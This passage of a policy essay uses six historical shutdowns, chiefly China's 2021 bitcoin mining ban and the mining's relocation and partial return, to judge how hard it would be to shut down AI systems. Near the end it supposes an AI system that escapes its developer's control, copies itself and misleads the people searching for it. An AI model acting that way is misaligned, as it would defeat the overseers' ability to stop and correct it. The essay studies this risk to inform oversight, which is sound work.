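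The machines left the country. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes lorries full of them crossing the border, and Kazakh mining companies inundated with calls from Chinese owners looking for space. Other machines went to North America, especially Texas. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the global hashrate was back at 194 EH/s by 21 December 2021 and had reached a record 248 EH/s by February 2022.

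Bitcoin's rules encouraged this because they adjust the difficulty of the guessing to keep the supply of new coins nearly constant, at about 900 a day in 2021. When the hashrate fell from 197 to 57, each remaining machine would therefore earn, on average, about 3.4 times as many coins once the difficulty had adjusted. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) concludes that a national ban should move mining to other countries without permanently reducing it, unless the ban also lowers the price of bitcoin.

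Some of the mining probably never left China, even though the country's reported share was zero in July and August 2021. In September the reported share rose to 22%. Nobody could have built so many hidden sites in a month, so Cambridge's researchers think it more likely that many miners had kept working and disguised their location by routing their traffic through other countries.

Officials kept looking for bitcoin miners after China's 2021 ban. In 2022 Shanghai's authorities told data-centre operators to check their own sites and sign a pledge not to mine, or face higher electricity prices and damage to their credit records. But by October 2025 China was back in third place worldwide, with a 14% share of bitcoin mining, as miners took advantage of cheap power and a boom in data-centre construction, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*.

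Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, reports that shutdowns in Xinjiang in December 2025 stopped about 400,000 mining machines. At roughly 3 kilowatts each, those machines drew about 1,200 MW, four-fifths of the power drawn by the data centres that left Virginia's grid in July 2024. Some miners have their own electricity, but a load of that size is hard to conceal. Local officials or power companies probably knew about much of it and tolerated it. If so, the mining continued as much because people were unwilling to stop it as because they failed to detect it. Even after the shutdowns, China had 12.2% of the world's mining in the third quarter of 2026.

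Venezuela reaffirmed its mining ban in May 2026, but its hashrate rose by about a fifth in the following quarter. Philpot cites a specialist who attributes most Venezuelan mining to the state. A government that ordered companies to stop their AI systems might also exempt its own.

### The six cases and the five tests

| Case | Reach | Speed | Authority | Willingness | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
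| Metsamor | both reactors | about three months | clear | strong in 1989, gone by 1993 | one restarted after 6.5 years |
| Chernobyl | all three, eventually | over 14 years | clear | depended on foreign money | still off |
| Bitcoin in China | many hidden sites missed | weeks | clear | strong in Beijing, weaker locally | moved abroad, partly returned |
| Huawei equipment | 42% of applications by June 2026 | over six years so far | clear | strong in principle, long underfunded | permanent where complete |
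| Japan's reactors | all 50 | nearly 14 months | came from withheld approvals | public divided, government wanted restarts | almost two years at zero, then gradual restarts |
| US civil aircraft | about 4,500, but not hijackers | two and a half hours | improvised, and obeyed | immediate | two days, as needed |

Authority caused less trouble than the other tests. In the four failures, officials had a clear legal right to act, and in the fastest success Sliney acted without first asking whether he had one. This pattern may not hold for AI, because governments had regulated electricity, telephones and aviation for decades before these cases arose.

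Having a central operator made a shutdown faster but didn't make it last. The FAA could reach every pilot through a few control centres, while the Huawei order depended on well over a hundred separate projects and the bitcoin ban on countless owners. But Metsamor and Chernobyl also had a single operator each, who could restart a reactor as easily as stop it.

Visible emergencies had a similar effect. The September 11 attacks, the Fukushima accident and the Armenian earthquake each made a shutdown politically possible within hours or months. Huawei's equipment and bitcoin mining had caused no visible disaster, and in both cases the people who had to carry out the order gave it less priority than the officials who issued it. Alarm also fades, and by 1993 Armenians were more worried about the cold than about another earthquake.

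How long people expect a shutdown to last may matter even more. Hardly anyone had a good substitute for flying across the United States, but travellers could wait two days. The same order for six months would have bankrupted airlines and met fierce opposition. Officials could also say what had to happen before flights resumed, such as searching aircraft and tightening airport security. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, officials might not be able to say what had to happen before the shutdown ended, because nobody could be sure that every hidden copy was gone.

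Of these shutdowns, only China's bitcoin mining ban left rivals ready to take over the activity. When Chinese mines closed, every miner elsewhere earned more. No other country gained by running Japan's reactors when they stopped, and American airlines didn't lose their domestic routes to foreign competitors during the grounding. An AI shutdown would have the same problem as the bitcoin ban, because a rival country could gain customers and military advantage. This pressure comes from people who never used the system, so it is separate from the lock-in argument, which concerns the system's own users.

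### Six cases chosen for contrast

Two successes in six attempts don't show how often shutdowns succeed, because these cases were chosen for their different outcomes. Companies routinely retire old power stations and data centres without attracting much attention, so a fuller sample would probably contain many more shutdowns that lasted.

Whether a shutdown succeeded can also depend on its purpose. China wanted to save energy and cut carbon emissions at home, and its bitcoin mining ban achieved a good deal by that standard, even though the worldwide network recovered. However, the ban did not cause all of the decline in China's share of mining. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* found that the share had been falling for some time before the crackdown.

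None of these systems acted to preserve itself. People lobbied Ukraine's parliament to keep Chernobyl's reactors running and moved unplugged mining machines to new sites because they wanted the electricity, the jobs or the coins. An AI system could have human defenders like these and also act on its own behalf, by copying itself or misleading the people looking for it, so these cases probably make stopping such a system look easier than it would be.

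Reactors, airliners and telephone masts were also hard to copy. Building another Metsamor would have taken years. Cryptocurrency-mining software is easy to copy, but it earns almost nothing without specialised chips, so even there the authorities were targeting hardware.

### How far the bitcoin parallel goes

Bitcoin mining is still the closest parallel to AI computing. Both use specialised chips in large buildings to turn electricity into something valuable, and both can run almost anywhere with power and an internet connection. They increasingly share sites. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, and that some expect to earn most of their 2026 revenue from work other than mining.

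AI hardware would also fit on lorries. The 20,000 chips that trained the trillion-weight model in the earlier example would fill 2,500 servers. At about 130 kilograms each, the servers would weigh 325 tonnes, or about 17 loads of 20 tonnes. Finding enough power would be harder, because the servers need 25 MW, not counting cooling. Kazakhstan ran short of power after the Chinese miners arrived. It suffered repeated outages, and by January 2022 its hashrate had fallen from its October peak.

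In some ways, AI is harder to move than cryptocurrency mining. *A Primer for Blockchain* (2019) includes an industry assessment that cryptocurrency mines need fewer generators and less temperature control than ordinary data centres. The assessment predicted that AI would be similarly undemanding, but this has held up poorly for the largest systems. A mining machine can work alone in a shed and tolerate interruptions. Ordinary large-scale training is harder to spread across many small sites because the chips have to work in step. A commercial AI service also has to be reachable by paying customers, which makes its owner easier to find than an anonymous miner.

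A trained AI model is much easier to move than a cryptocurrency-mining operation, because the hardware can stay behind. Chinese miners needed weeks or months to ship their machines and start again, while copying a model with a trillion weights abroad takes minutes.

Shutdowns also differ in how much disruption they cause. The Chinese notice described mining as contributing little to the economy, and few people in China lost a service they used when the mines closed. The government was attempting a fairly undisruptive shutdown, controlled the power companies, and had little need to worry about courts or elections, yet it still missed a lot of mining. But nobody in Beijing thought that a hidden bitcoin mine might kill people. A government that feared this would search harder and punish local officials who ignored violations.

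*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes using computing providers to help enforce AI rules, calls international coordination essential, partly because AI developers and computing providers might relocate to countries with less scrutiny. Bitcoin mining shows how strong the incentive to relocate can become as more countries join a ban. If countries with a share s of the world's mining all stopped and the price of bitcoin stayed the same, each remaining machine would eventually earn 1/(1 − s) times as much. In January 2022 the five largest mining countries had 83% of the world's mining, so a ban that worked in all five would have multiplied each remaining machine's earnings by about six. A ban covering 95% would multiply them by 20.

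AI prices don't follow such an exact rule, but a country that kept its data centres on while others closed theirs could charge desperate customers a great deal. Its supply of chips would limit how many customers it could serve, so the countries taking part in the shutdown would also have to stop it from importing more chips. China could have tried this with bitcoin in 2021, because the four companies that made most of the world's mining machines were all Chinese, but it let them keep exporting when it closed the mines.
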